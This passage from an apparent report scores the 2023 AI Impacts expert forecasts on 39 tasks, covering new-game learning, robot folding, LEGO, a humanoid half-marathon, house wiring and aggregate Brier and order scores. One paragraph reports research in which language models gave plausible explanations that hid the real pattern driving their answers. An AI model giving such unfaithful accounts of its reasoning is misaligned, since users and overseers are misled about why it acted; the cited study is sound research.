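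The task is **untested**. "Not met" would be fair if KataGo's run counts as a serious attempt, but Wu was trying to use less computing power, not to stay within 50,000 games. A lab could test the task by giving a program only the rules, stopping its training after 50,000 games and seeing whether it beats a version of KataGo as strong as the best professionals.

### An unfamiliar game in ten minutes

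Here the AI gets a randomly selected computer game, possibly a difficult one, and less than ten minutes of game time to learn it. It must then play about as well as a human novice. It is allowed to train on other games beforehand.

Researchers are still actively studying the ability to learn a new game quickly. The best-known test is ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, it challenges agents to adapt on the fly to new interactive environments. Each game is a set of small 2D puzzles without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize designed the games so that ordinary people can solve them.

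A model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It then let the model keep its earlier reasoning, which helps it remember what each button does, and condense old material when its memory filled up. In one game, no leading model had got past the first of six levels with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings.

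ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize prefers the lower figure for comparing companies, but the higher one is more relevant to the survey, which lets a lab use any software it likes. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* describes as the latest frontier model, so these scores may be out of date.

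ARC-AGI-3 still differs from the survey's task in an important way, because its games wait while the player thinks about each move. The survey's task could select a car race or a 3D shooter, where the player has to steer or aim while everything moves. A lab could pause the game while its model thinks, and the survey's wording arguably permits this because it limits game time rather than real time. But pausing 20 times a second is awkward, and it wouldn't work in an online match.

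Commercial games provide some evidence too. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game from 2004. That takes planning over many hours, but the game wasn't new to the model, whose training data almost certainly included guides to it. The game is also turn-based, and finishing it doesn't show how well the model played after ten minutes. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, comes closer to what the task requires. It plays 3D games from the screen image, including some it hadn't trained on, though it was less successful in those.

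The task is **untested**, because no known experiment combines a random choice of game with the ten-minute limit and a human comparison. A lenient reader could judge it "probably met", since novices often play very badly in their first ten minutes. To test it properly, researchers could draw 100 games at random from those released after a model's training ended, then give the model and a group of newcomers ten minutes with each.

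### Explaining a machine's moves

The last task covers any computer game that a machine can play well. The AI must explain why the machine makes its moves, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman".

Suppose a chess program moves its knight, and a language model explains that the knight now threatens the queen. Many people would accept this explanation even if the program chose the move because it blocks the king's escape, and would have played it without the threat. One could check by moving the queen out of the knight's reach and running the program again. If it still moves the knight to the same square, the threat to the queen was not the deciding reason.

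AI Impacts was aware of this difference. Another of its questions asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know an AI's "true reasons", defined as a correct explanation of its internal decision-making. The task about games only requires an explanation that "feels" complete, so a plausible story could be enough.

Language models can easily produce plausible stories. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the answer was always A. The models then often chose A for new questions even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. It is harder to get true explanations. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess ideas from DeepMind's program AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters, who afterwards solved more positions of the same kind. This suggests that people can learn some of a program's real reasons, but grandmasters are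 not laymen, and they learned from example moves rather than a short explanation.

The verdict is **probably met**. A lab could give a language model the game program's assessment of each possible move and have it describe the main difference between the moves in two sentences. In fast games such as StarCraft II, the model could explain a whole attack instead of hundreds of separate clicks. Alexander dates the achievement to 2022, which looks too early, since ChatGPT then often lost track of the pieces in a chess game. A strict reader who wants true explanations, or evidence from many games, could call the task untested. Researchers could settle both points by having laymen rate explanations from several kinds of game, then changing the positions to see whether the stated reasons affected the moves.

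## Physical work: laundry, LEGO, a street race and house wiring

Four of the 39 tasks need a robot body. The respondents expected robots to fold laundry first and win a street race later, but robots have done far better at racing.

| Task | 50% date | Verdict | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | By about 2030, 24th of the 39 | Not met | Lenient: untested |
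| Assemble any LEGO set | Between about 2030 and 2033, 29th | Not met | Lenient: untested |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | Between about 2030 and 2033, 31st | Probably met | Lenient: met |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Untested | Strict: not met |

Of these dates, Grace and colleagues give only the one for the wiring. The others are again limits inferred from the order of the tasks in their chart.

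### The street race

The AI must beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, using a robot body with two legs. The best evidence comes from a longer race, a half-marathon (21.1 km) for humanoid robots that Beijing's E-Town development area has held twice. ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) gives the results of both:

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
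|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | More than 100 |
| Winner | Tiangong Ultra | Lightning, from the phone maker Honor |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Average time per 5 km | 38:05 | 11:57 |

Lightning, whose name some reports translate as Flash, also beat the human half-marathon record of 57:20. (ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) gives the record as 56:42, but the robot was faster than that too.)

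The human road record for 5 km is 12:49, which Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia ran in 2021. Lightning averaged 52 seconds less than that per 5 km, and it must have run at least one of its first four 5 km stretches faster than the record. If each had taken 12:49 or longer, those 20 km would have taken at least 51:16, which is more than Lightning needed for the whole course.

**Remote control.** China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that most of the robots in the 2025 race could hardly move without their operators, who guided them throughout. In 2026 about 40% navigated autonomously, including the winner. The organisers encouraged this by multiplying the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that the fastest robot, also from Honor, was remote-controlled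 and finished in 48:19, a pace of 11:27 per 5 km. After the multiplier, its time counted as about 57:59.

The survey doesn't explicitly require the racing robot to be autonomous, though it rules out further human input in the wiring task. Still, the survey was about AI, and a robot steered by a person is weaker evidence of what AI can do, even if software keeps it upright. The question of autonomy matters less because Lightning navigated by itself and was fast enough.

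Lightning hit a barricade during its final sprint and fell, and staff had to make adjustments before it could finish. Robots crashed throughout the race, and teams were allowed to pick them up, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Associated Press' *A Humanoid Robot Sprints to Victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that one robot fell flat at the start line. A robot that needs a person to lift it has not really completed a race by itself, but Lightning fell close to the finish, so it had probably already run 5 km at record pace without such help.

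Batteries are less of a problem over the survey's distance. Tiangong Ultra's team changed its battery three times during the 2025 race, so each battery lasted about 5 km on average, even at that slow pace.

Robots have since become faster over short distances. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, and won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026). The races took place in a speed skating arena, so they give little evidence of how well robots can handle kerbs and street corners or run long distances.

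The verdict is **probably met**. No robot is known to have raced the fastest people over 5 km. In Beijing the robots and the human runners ran the same route in separate lanes, and the best man took 1:07:47, much slower than the world record. A lenient reader could fairly treat these gaps as formalities and call the task "met". The main doubt is whether a robot could run safely in a crowd at 25 km/h, but a lab could give it a clear lane, and the task's wording doesn't require it to share one. The task was feasible by April 2026, about four to seven years before its 50% date.

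### Folding laundry

For this task, the AI must fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A robot that folds perfectly but takes two minutes per shirt would fail.

There appears to be no published measurement of how fast shop employees fold clothes. As a rough estimate, a practised person probably needs 10 to 20 seconds to fold a T-shirt. Most robots are so much slower that a more accurate estimate would hardly change the verdict.

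Robots have improved a great deal. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, took about 25 minutes to fold a towel. In 2022 a system called SpeedFolding folded crumpled garments in just under two minutes on average, with a success rate of 93%. Recent research still allows robots minutes rather than seconds. *χ₀* (2026) and *WARP-RM* (2026), which present methods of training robot arms, both include tests on T-shirts, and *ClothDojo* (2026) tests flattening and folding separately:

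| Study | What the robot must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| *χ₀*, February | Flatten a T-shirt, fold it and put it in the centre of the table | 180 seconds |
| *WARP-RM*, June | Take a crumpled T-shirt from a bin, flatten it, fold it and move it to a corner | 240 seconds |
| *ClothDojo*, November | Flatten a garment | 60 seconds |
| *ClothDojo*, November | Fold a garment | 40 seconds |

A robot may finish well before the limit, so these figures are not folding times. The training data in *WARP-RM* is a better guide to folding speed. The robot learned from demonstrations in which people operated its arms, and these took up to 60 seconds even in the efficient set and up to 120 in the slowest. A robot that imitates its operators will usually be about as slow as they are, unless its developers also train it to work faster.

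Failures slow it down further. *WARP-RM* measures successful folds per hour and counts the full four minutes for every failure. Suppose a robot folds 18 of 20 shirts in 70 seconds each and fails on the other two. It takes 29 minutes to fold the 18 shirts, or about 37 per hour, and the two failures account for more than a quarter of that time. A person who takes 20 seconds per shirt folds 180 in an hour.

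**Quality.** Some tests count rather untidy folding as a success. *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (2025) compares the outlines of a garment folded by the robot and one folded by a person, and counts the fold as a success if the area they share is more than 80% of the total area they cover. A shirt that covered 24% more of the table than the person's could pass, though it might not be neat enough for a shop. The comparison also doesn't detect creases or a sleeve bunched up inside.

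Two newer studies judge the result more directly. In *FoldNet++* (2026), human experts decide whether a T-shirt is folded neatly enough. *RoboFolDeX* (2026) scores neatness from 0 to 5, because robots with similar success rates can differ greatly in how well and how quickly they fold. The top score means the result approaches careful human folding.

**Range of garments.** Most of these tests use T-shirts, but a clothes shop also sells jeans, thick jumpers and shirts with buttons. *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* covers long-sleeved garments, skirts and trousers. The robot in *χ₀* also handles collared shirts, but it hangs them on a rack instead of folding them.

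**Company claims.** Robotics companies publish many videos of robots folding clothes, usually without saying how many attempts they left out. A few give figures, all of them the companies' own:

- Dyna Robotics claimed in 2025 that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours with a success rate above 99%, at about 60% of human speed.
- Physical Intelligence claimed in November 2025 that its robot had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.
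- Weave Robotics, which sells a folding robot for homes, says that a load takes 30 to 90 minutes. Its staff help remotely when the robot gets stuck.

Dyna's robot came closest to human speed, but it folded napkins, which are flat, square and all the same size. If a load contains 30 items, Weave's robot takes one to three minutes per item.

A lab could also build a special machine for folding. Clothing factories have machines that fold a shirt in a few seconds once a worker has laid it flat. Robot arms would then only have to pick up each garment and spread it out, but that is a large part of the difficulty. *ClothDojo* allows more time for flattening than for folding. The word "laundry" suggests garments from a dryer, which are more crumpled than those a customer has just unfolded, so a shop employee often has an easier start.

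The verdict is **not met**, mainly because of speed. A more lenient verdict of "untested" would also be reasonable, since no known test has timed a robot and a group of shop employees on the same pile of clothes. The forecast date hasn't passed, so the forecast could still prove about right.

### Assembling a LEGO set

The LEGO task covers any set and requires "non-specialized robotics hardware". When AI Impacts first asked the question in 2016, the most advanced robot could join single large pieces.

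Robots have since built small LEGO models. In 2025 a group at Carnegie Mellon University had two robot arms assemble various shapes from ordinary LEGO bricks. The arms used a tool that the group had designed to hold and release bricks, which the word "non-specialized" arguably rules out. In the same year the company Generalist released a video of arms with simple grippers copying a stack of a few bricks that a person had just put together.

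A LEGO set is much harder than a stack, for several reasons.

The studs on a LEGO brick are 8 millimetres apart, and a flat plate is about 3 millimetres thick. The robot has to pick a piece this small out of a heap, turn it the right way up and place it to within a fraction of a millimetre. Its fingers often hide the piece from the camera at the moment of contact.

LEGO bricks hold together by friction, so the robot has to press them into place. If it presses on a part that sticks out without support, such as an aeroplane's wing, the part may bend or break off. To prevent this, the robot needs a second hand in the right place underneath, where a person would put a finger without thinking. It also has to feel whether the piece has clicked in or is sitting slightly crooked.

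Suppose a LEGO set has 1,000 pieces and a robot places each one correctly 99.9% of the time. Its chance of building the whole set without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99% per piece, the chance is about 0.004%. The robot can correct the mistakes it notices, but some aren't obvious. A piece that is one stud out of place at step 50 may cause no trouble until step 300, when another piece doesn't fit and the robot has to take apart much of what it has built.

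**Instructions.** LEGO manuals are almost entirely pictures, and the builder has to work out what changed from one to the next. In 2022 Wang and colleagues at Stanford University presented a program that turns these pictures into a list of building steps. They tested whether the steps were right, but not whether a robot could carry them out. Reading the manual is probably the easiest part of the task for a leading lab now, because it doesn't require a robot.

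The verdict is **not met**, because "any" covers sets with thousands of pieces and sets with rubber bands, strings and stickers. A lenient reader could say "untested", since none of these projects tried to build complete shop-bought sets.

### Wiring a new house

In the last task, the AI gets one sentence of instructions and the information a human electrician would get, such as the house plans. It must then physically install the wiring "without more input from humans", a condition the software tasks also have.

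An electrician usually does this in two visits. On the first, before the walls are closed, they fix boxes for sockets and switches to the frame, drill holes through it and pull cable from box to box. After other workers have put up the wall panels, the electrician comes back to connect the sockets, switches and lights. Robots and other machines have done parts of this work, mostly in easier settings:

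| Step | Closest known result |
|---|---|
| Read the plans and mark positions | Robots print full-size plans on the floors of building sites |
| Drill holes | Hilti's Jaibot drills ceilings from a digital plan after a worker brings it into position |
| Fix boxes and pull cable | Robot arms have threaded a cable through a row of clips in a laboratory |
| Strip and connect wires | Factory machines strip wires and attach connectors in fixed positions |
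| Test the circuits | Instruments take the measurements after a person connects them |

Cable is hard for a robot to handle because it bends like cloth but springs back, and it can catch on a hole several metres away, out of the robot's sight. The robot must then decide whether to pull harder, which may damage the insulation, or go back and free the cable. It must also climb to the ceiling, reach behind pipes and carry its own tools and materials.

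Testing doesn't catch every mistake either. If a robot leaves a screw slightly loose, the circuit may pass its test but overheat years later. Electricians rely partly on the feel of the screw as it tightens.

In many places an official also has to inspect the wiring before the walls are closed. It's unclear from the survey whether an inspection would count as human input. It shouldn't if the inspector just passes the work, because that doesn't help the AI do it. A list of faults to correct would help, although human electricians get those too.

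The verdict is **untested** because no lab is known to have tried the whole job. This doesn't suggest that the task is already feasible. If robots can't yet fold shirts at human speed, it would be very surprising for a year's work by a lab to produce one that could wire a house, so "not met" is also a fair verdict. The forecast is for 2040, which is still many years away.

### Why running came before folding

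Researchers expected the opposite order, with laundry before the race, in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Alexander lists the 2016 forecasts as mid-2021 for laundry and 2026 for the race. In the 2023 forecasts, laundry was seven places ahead of the race.

As in mathematics, the respondents may have expected AI to do last whatever people find hardest. But elite runners are rare because of the limits of the human heart, lungs and muscles, and those limits don't apply to robots. A motor can deliver the same power for as long as it has electricity and stays cool. Folding laundry requires a sense of touch, which gives people a large advantage, because they have about 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of each hand.

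Running also suits the way developers train robots. A running robot repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times, and developers can simulate the contact between stiff legs and hard ground fairly well. Success is easy to measure from the robot's speed and whether it falls. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, and the robots learned to walk on flat ground in less than four minutes.

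Cloth is much harder to simulate, because a shirt can crumple in countless ways and its folds can cover most of it. *FoldNet++* provides simulated T-shirts for training and examines how well the skills transfer to real ones. *RoboFolDeX* contains more than 2,000 hours of experience from real robots. That is a lot for a robotics project, but 4,000 simulated runners would gather 2,000 hours in half an hour, even if the simulation ran no faster than real time.

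The race result is therefore weak evidence about the other three tasks. BGR reports that Du Xiaodi, an engineer on Lightning's team, told Reuters that faster running helps develop stronger structures and better cooling, with industrial uses later on. Neither would help a robot feel whether a brick has clicked into place. Progress on handwork will depend more on better touch sensors, more practice data and robots that learn from their own mistakes, and a lab could advance quickly on all of these without entering a race.

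## How the 39 forecasts score as a set

The table lists the 39 tasks in the order the researchers expected AI to be able to do them. The evidence dates are often later than when a lab could first have done the task. "Unclear" means that AI can probably do the task now but may not have been able to by the 50% date.

| | Task | 50% date | Verdict | Deciding evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
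| 1 | Write simple Python code | About 2025 | Met | By February 2023 | Early, before the survey |
| 2 | Write a history essay | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | Mid-2023 | Probably early, before the survey |
| 3 | Beat people at Angry Birds | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | None, inferred | Unclear |
| 4 | Answer easily searched factoids | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | August 2025 | Unclear |
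| 5 | Play World Series poker | 2028 or earlier | Met | 2019 | Early, before the survey |
| 6 | Read aloud like a voice actor | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | 2025 | Unclear |
| 7 | Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | 2024 | Probably early |
| 8 | Answer open-ended factual questions | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | 2024 | Probably early |
| 9 | Translate like a fluent amateur | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | 2024 | Probably early |
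| 10 | Group images of unseen objects | 2028 or earlier | Met | 2021 | Early, before the survey |
| 11 | Imitate a new song by an artist | 2028 or earlier | Untested | None | Open |
| 12 | Answer questions with no settled answer | 2028 or earlier | Met | By February 2023 | Early, before the survey |
| 13 | Beat the best at StarCraft II from video | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | 2019 | Probably early |
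| 14 | Build a payment website | 2028 or earlier | Probably met | 2026 | Probably early |
| 15 | Provide telephone banking | 2028 or earlier | Disputed | 2026 | Open |
| 16 | Translate speech after subtitled films | 2028 or earlier | Untested | None | Open |
| 17 | Beat novices at Atari after 20 minutes | 2028 or earlier | Untested | None | Open |
| 18 | Fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier | Met | March 2026 | Early |
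| 19 | Film a scene from a new angle | By about 2030 | Probably met | November 2025 | Probably early |
| 20 | Compose a Top 40 song | By about 2030 | Probably met | June 2026 | Probably early |
| 21 | Recognise an object after one picture | By about 2030 | Probably met | 2022 | Probably early |
| 22 | Beat testers at all Atari games | By about 2030 | Probably met | March 2020 | Probably early, before the survey |
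| 23 | Learn to sort longer lists | By about 2030 | Disputed | February 2023 | Open |
| 24 | Fold laundry | By about 2030 | Not met | November 2026 | Open |
| 25 | Play a random new game | By about 2030 | Untested | None | Open |
| 26 | Write a bestselling novel or story | About 2030 | Disputed | 2026 | Open |
| 27 | Translate a newly discovered language | 2030 to 2033 | Untested | None | Open |
| 28 | Explain a machine's moves | 2030 to 2033 | Probably met | None, inferred | Probably early |
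| 29 | Assemble any LEGO set | 2030 to 2033 | Not met | 2025 | Open |
| 30 | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2030 to 2033 | Met | December 2025 | Early |
| 31 | Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2030 to 2033 | Probably met | April 2026 | Probably early |
| 32 | Win at Go with a human's practice | 2030 to 2033 | Untested | None | Open |
| 33 | Find and repair a security flaw | 2030 to 2033 | Probably met | August 2025 | Probably early |
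| 34 | Work out a virtual world's equations | 2035 | Probably met | 2025 | Probably early |
| 35 | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Probably met | 2026 | Probably early |
| 36 | Wire a new house | 2040 | Untested | None | Open |
| 37 | Research and write a machine-learning paper | 2042 | Not met | 2026 | Open |
| 38 | Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2045 | Probably met | October 2026 | Probably early |
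| 39 | Solve a long-standing open problem | 2050 | Probably met | November 2026 | Probably early |

### A strict count and a lenient one

The strict count, which includes only the tasks rated "met", is 6. The lenient count adds the 20 rated "probably met", for a total of 26. Of the other 13 tasks, 3 are disputed, 3 are not met and 7 are untested.

The lenient count is closer to the question the researchers answered, but it depends much more on judgment. For 12 of the 20 "probably met" tasks, including Angry Birds, the payment website and the open mathematics problem, a reasonable reader could choose a less favourable verdict. Without those 12, the lenient count falls to 14. If every task gets its most favourable reasonable verdict, the count rises to 32.

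### Forecasts whose dates lie in the future

Most of the 50% dates have not arrived yet, so judging the forecasts only by how early AI did the tasks it has already done would make even a perfect set look far too slow.

Suppose researchers give each of 100 tasks an even chance of being feasible within 27 years, and they are exactly right. If each remaining task is equally likely to become feasible in any given year, about eight will be feasible after the first three years or so. Those eight will have come about 25 years early on average. The other 92 can't be late yet, so the only forecasts that look wrong will be ones that look too cautious. Statisticians call this problem censoring, because the observations stop before most of the outcomes are known.

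The solution is to choose one date and compare the probabilities the researchers gave of each task being feasible by then with the share of tasks that were. In the example, they gave each task a chance of about 8%, and 8% of the tasks became feasible. This test works for tasks with near or distant forecast dates, and it includes tasks that have not yet become feasible.

The natural date for scoring the 39 forecasts as a set is December 2026, about 3.2 years after the survey. Adding up the probabilities that each task will be feasible by then gives the expected number of feasible tasks. For example, three tasks with a probability of one third each add one to the total.

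### The expected number

An exact sum would start from the individual answers, which AI Impacts publishes in anonymised form. An approximate one needs only the 50% dates and an assumption about the shape of the curves. The simplest shape is the exponential, in which the remaining doubt halves every *m* years, where *m* is the time from the survey to the 50% date. The probability by December 2026 is then

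1 − 2^(−3.2/*m*)

Two of the survey's broader questions make it possible to test this shape. Adamczewski gives three points on each of their aggregate forecasts, calculated by the survey team's method:

| Machines can do better and more cheaply than people | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, survey | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every task, exponential | 2031 | 2047 | 2079 |
| Every occupation, survey | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
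| Every occupation, exponential | 2051 | 2110 | 2225 |

The exponential fits the first half of both curves almost perfectly and the second half badly. The bad fit matters little here because December 2026 falls in the first half for nearly all of the 39 tasks. But researchers probably disagreed less about single tasks than about the whole economy, so the task curves may start more slowly and then rise more steeply.

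The three machine-learning research tasks illustrate the calculation. Grace and colleagues put the replication 12 years after the survey and the research paper 19 years after it. For fine-tuning, the 50% date is 2028 at the latest, so the calculation uses 5 for *m*.

| Task | *m* | Calculation | Probability by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | 5 | 1 − 2^(−0.64) | 36% |
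| Replicate a paper | 12 | 1 − 2^(−0.27) | 17% |
| Research and write a paper | 19 | 1 − 2^(−0.17) | 11% |

The probabilities add up to 0.64, so the researchers expected fewer than one of these three tasks to be feasible by now. One is feasible by the strict count, and two are by the lenient count.

We can extend this to all 39 tasks by placing the first task at 2025, the 18th at 2028, the 26th at 2030 and the 33rd at 2033, with the tasks in between spaced evenly. The last six have known dates. **The expected number is then between 13 and 14.** If every uncertain date is set to its latest limit, the number falls to about 11. A steeper curve (a gamma distribution with a shape of 2) gives between 11 and 12.

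How the question was framed matters more than these details. For machines doing every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing, 34 in the fixed-years framing, and 24 with the two combined. If the dates for the 39 tasks differ in the same proportion, the fixed-probabilities group expected about 17 of the tasks to be feasible by now and the fixed-years group about 10.

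All of these estimates lie between the strict count of 6 and the lenient count of 26, so the researchers were too optimistic about AI if only full demonstrations count, and too cautious if "probably met" is enough. It is more likely that they were too cautious, because the survey asked about feasibility. But that conclusion depends on the 12 debatable verdicts. Without them, the lenient count is 14, almost exactly what the researchers expected.

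### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. It is the average squared difference between each task's probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Task | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | (0.36 − 1)² = 0.41 | (0.36 − 1)² = 0.41 |
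| Replicate a paper | (0.17 − 0)² = 0.03 | (0.17 − 1)² = 0.69 |
| Research and write a paper | (0.11 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.11 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The verdict on the replication task alone moves the average score from well below 0.25 to well above it. With the estimated probabilities for all 39 tasks, the scores are about 0.16 on the strict count and 0.30 on the lenient one.

The strict score is less impressive than it looks because only 6 of the 39 tasks count as successes, so low probabilities score well whether or not the forecaster knows which tasks will succeed. Someone who gave every task a 15% chance would have scored 0.13, though nobody could have known in 2023 to choose 15%.

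Both scores also overstate the typical respondent's accuracy, because they assess the average of many people's answers. Suppose one researcher gives a task 10% and another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their own scores are 0.81 and 0.01, an average of 0.41, but their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. With squared errors, the average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. Grace and colleagues similarly note that answers varied too much for many of them to be close to the truth, but that the average of many such answers can still be fairly accurate.

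### What distorts the comparison

| Distortion | How it makes the forecasts look |
|---|---|
| AI could already do some tasks at the time of the survey | Too slow |
| Tasks with distant dates can so far only come early | Too slow |
| Some "probably met" verdicts may be too generous | Too slow |
| Demonstrations come after feasibility | Too fast |
| Untested tasks count as unmet | Too fast |

Scoring at a fixed date removes the second distortion. The others remain.

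**Tasks already feasible.** AI could probably do at least six of the tasks by October 2023: the Python code, the history essay, poker, grouping images, questions with no settled answer, and all Atari games. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader dismissed the 2022 round as "total garbage" because its respondents had put such achievements years in the future. That goes too far, as most of the tasks were still open, but these six say nothing about how well researchers predict. Without them, 33 tasks remain:

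| | All 39 tasks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 13 to 14 | About 10 |
| Strict count | 6 | 2 |
| Lenient count | 26 | 20 |

Only fine-tuning and the Putnam contest remain in the strict count. Four more tasks (StarCraft II, recognising an object from one picture, transcription and ordinary translation) may also have been feasible by about the time of the survey. If they are left out too, the expected number is about 9 and the lenient count is 16.

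A demonstration can come a year or more after a task becomes feasible, so the strict count for December 2026 could be closer to the number of tasks that were feasible in December 2025. The researchers expected about 10 tasks to be feasible by December 2025, which is still more than 6. A one-year delay explains less than half of the gap, but many demonstrations will never happen because no lab has a reason to attempt them.

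The seven untested tasks add about 2 to the expected number but nothing to either count. If they turned out as the researchers expected, both counts would rise by about 2.

The 39 results also contain much less information than 39 independent tests would, because many of them share a cause. Better language models helped with essays, factual questions, translation, programming and proofs all at once. If progress in language models had stalled in 2024, many forecasts would have failed together.

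If the tasks were independent, the number of successes would typically differ from the expected number by about 3. Both counts would then be strong evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Now suppose instead that the outcomes of any two tasks have a correlation of 0.2. The 39 results are then worth only about as much as 4 or 5 independent ones:

39 ÷ (1 + 38 × 0.2) ≈ 4.5

With a correlation of 0.2, chosen only as an illustration, the typical difference rises to about 8. A count of 6 would then be unremarkable, and 26 only mildly surprising. Even a modest correlation makes it hard to conclude much from the totals.

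The verdicts are also connected, because most of the "probably met" ratings depend on similar guesses about what a rich lab could do in a year. If those guesses are too generous for one task, they are probably too generous for others.

### Results by kind of task

| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physical laws | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine-learning research | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
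| Software | 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Questions, essays and images | 7 | 3.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Games | 8 | 3.0 | 1 | 5 |
| Translation, speech and telephone banking | 6 | 2.6 | 0 | 3 |
| Novels and songs | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Physical work | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

**Mathematics** is furthest ahead of the forecasts on both counts. On the lenient count, AI can do all four tasks, although the researchers expected fewer than one. Their forecasts imply a chance of at most about 8% that all four would be feasible by now, since that was the chance they gave the least likely task. The chance would be about 1 in 3,500 if the tasks were independent, but they aren't, because a system that can solve famous problems will also do well at contest problems.

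The strict count includes only the Putnam contest, which came 30th in the forecasts and is the only one of the six "met" tasks with a 50% date after 2028. One result would normally be weak evidence of a pattern, but this one agrees with the lenient count and there is little doubt about it.

**Machine-learning research** is also ahead of the forecasts on both counts, by a smaller margin. The researchers put the tasks in their own field in the right order and seem to have been wrong mainly about how long the replication would take.

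**Physical work** is close to the forecasts, though robots may look slow beside the systems that prove theorems. The expected number is 0.9, and the counts are 0 and 1. The researchers didn't expect robots to fold laundry or assemble LEGO sets by now. They also didn't expect a robot to outrun the fastest people so soon, so that forecast was probably too cautious, which can't be seen from the total.

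In two groups, **games** and **questions, essays and images**, the strict count is below the expected number and the lenient count is well above it. These groups also contain five of the six tasks that AI could probably do before the survey. Without those five, the groups' combined strict count falls from 3 to 0. Another problem with the games group is that three of its eight tasks are untested.

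The evidence about **software**, **language** and **creative work** is no clearer, because in each group the strict count is below the expected number and the lenient count is at or above it. The security repair task, 33rd in the forecasts, is the most striking individual case.

### The predicted order

Forecasters can get every date wrong and still put the tasks in the right order. To test the order, each task that AI has done is paired with each task that it hasn't. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the researchers put the task AI has done earlier. Perfect foresight would score 100%, and a random order would score about 50%.

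| Pairs in the predicted order | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 tasks | 72% | 67% |
| Without the six already feasible | 45% | 59% |

Among the 33 tasks that AI could not yet do at the time of the survey, the forecast order was little or no better than random on both counts, though the strict figure is based on only two successes. The full set of 39 forecasts looks moderately good, but much of that success comes from the six tasks that AI could already do, most of which the researchers had sensibly put near the start of the list.

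On the lenient count, the researchers could recognise the tasks that AI was close to doing, but their ordering of the rest had little predictive value. AI can probably do 12 of the first 13 tasks on the list, 6 of the next 13 and 8 of the last 13. Without the six early ones, the figures are 7 of 8, 5 of 12 and 8 of 13.

Much of the difficulty is in comparing unlike tasks. Grace and colleagues single out the long gap between the forecasts for a bestselling novel and for research mathematics. They compared it with the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly review of AI progress. In early 2024, the Index reported that AI was still ahead of people at understanding English and behind them at competition mathematics. The surveyed researchers expected that pattern to last. By the end of 2026, the evidence that AI could prove new theorems was stronger than the evidence that it could write a bestseller.

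## How forecasts for the same tasks changed, and how other forecasters did

AI Impacts has repeated many of its questions since 2016, and the answers seem to have moved in two directions. From 2022 to 2023 the 50% dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. The average change was 1.0 year earlier. But Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and for 15 of them the 2023 date was later. (They describe these as the tasks asked in 2016, although that survey's own paper lists 32, so the 18 may not be typical.)

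Forecast dates moved one year earlier on average between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but this understates how much opinion changed. The surveys were about fourteen months apart, so if researchers had kept giving the same number of years, every date would have moved 1.2 years later. The average predicted wait therefore shrank by about 2.2 years.

### Which dates moved later

Grace and colleagues' chart sorts the tasks by how much their forecasts changed. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved earlier by the most, followed by those for translating a newly discovered language, the Putnam contest and simple Python code. StarCraft, LEGO and laundry are at the other end of the chart, along with four more of the eight game tasks. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it apparently led researchers to revise their forecasts for language and reasoning tasks much more than those for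 games and robots.

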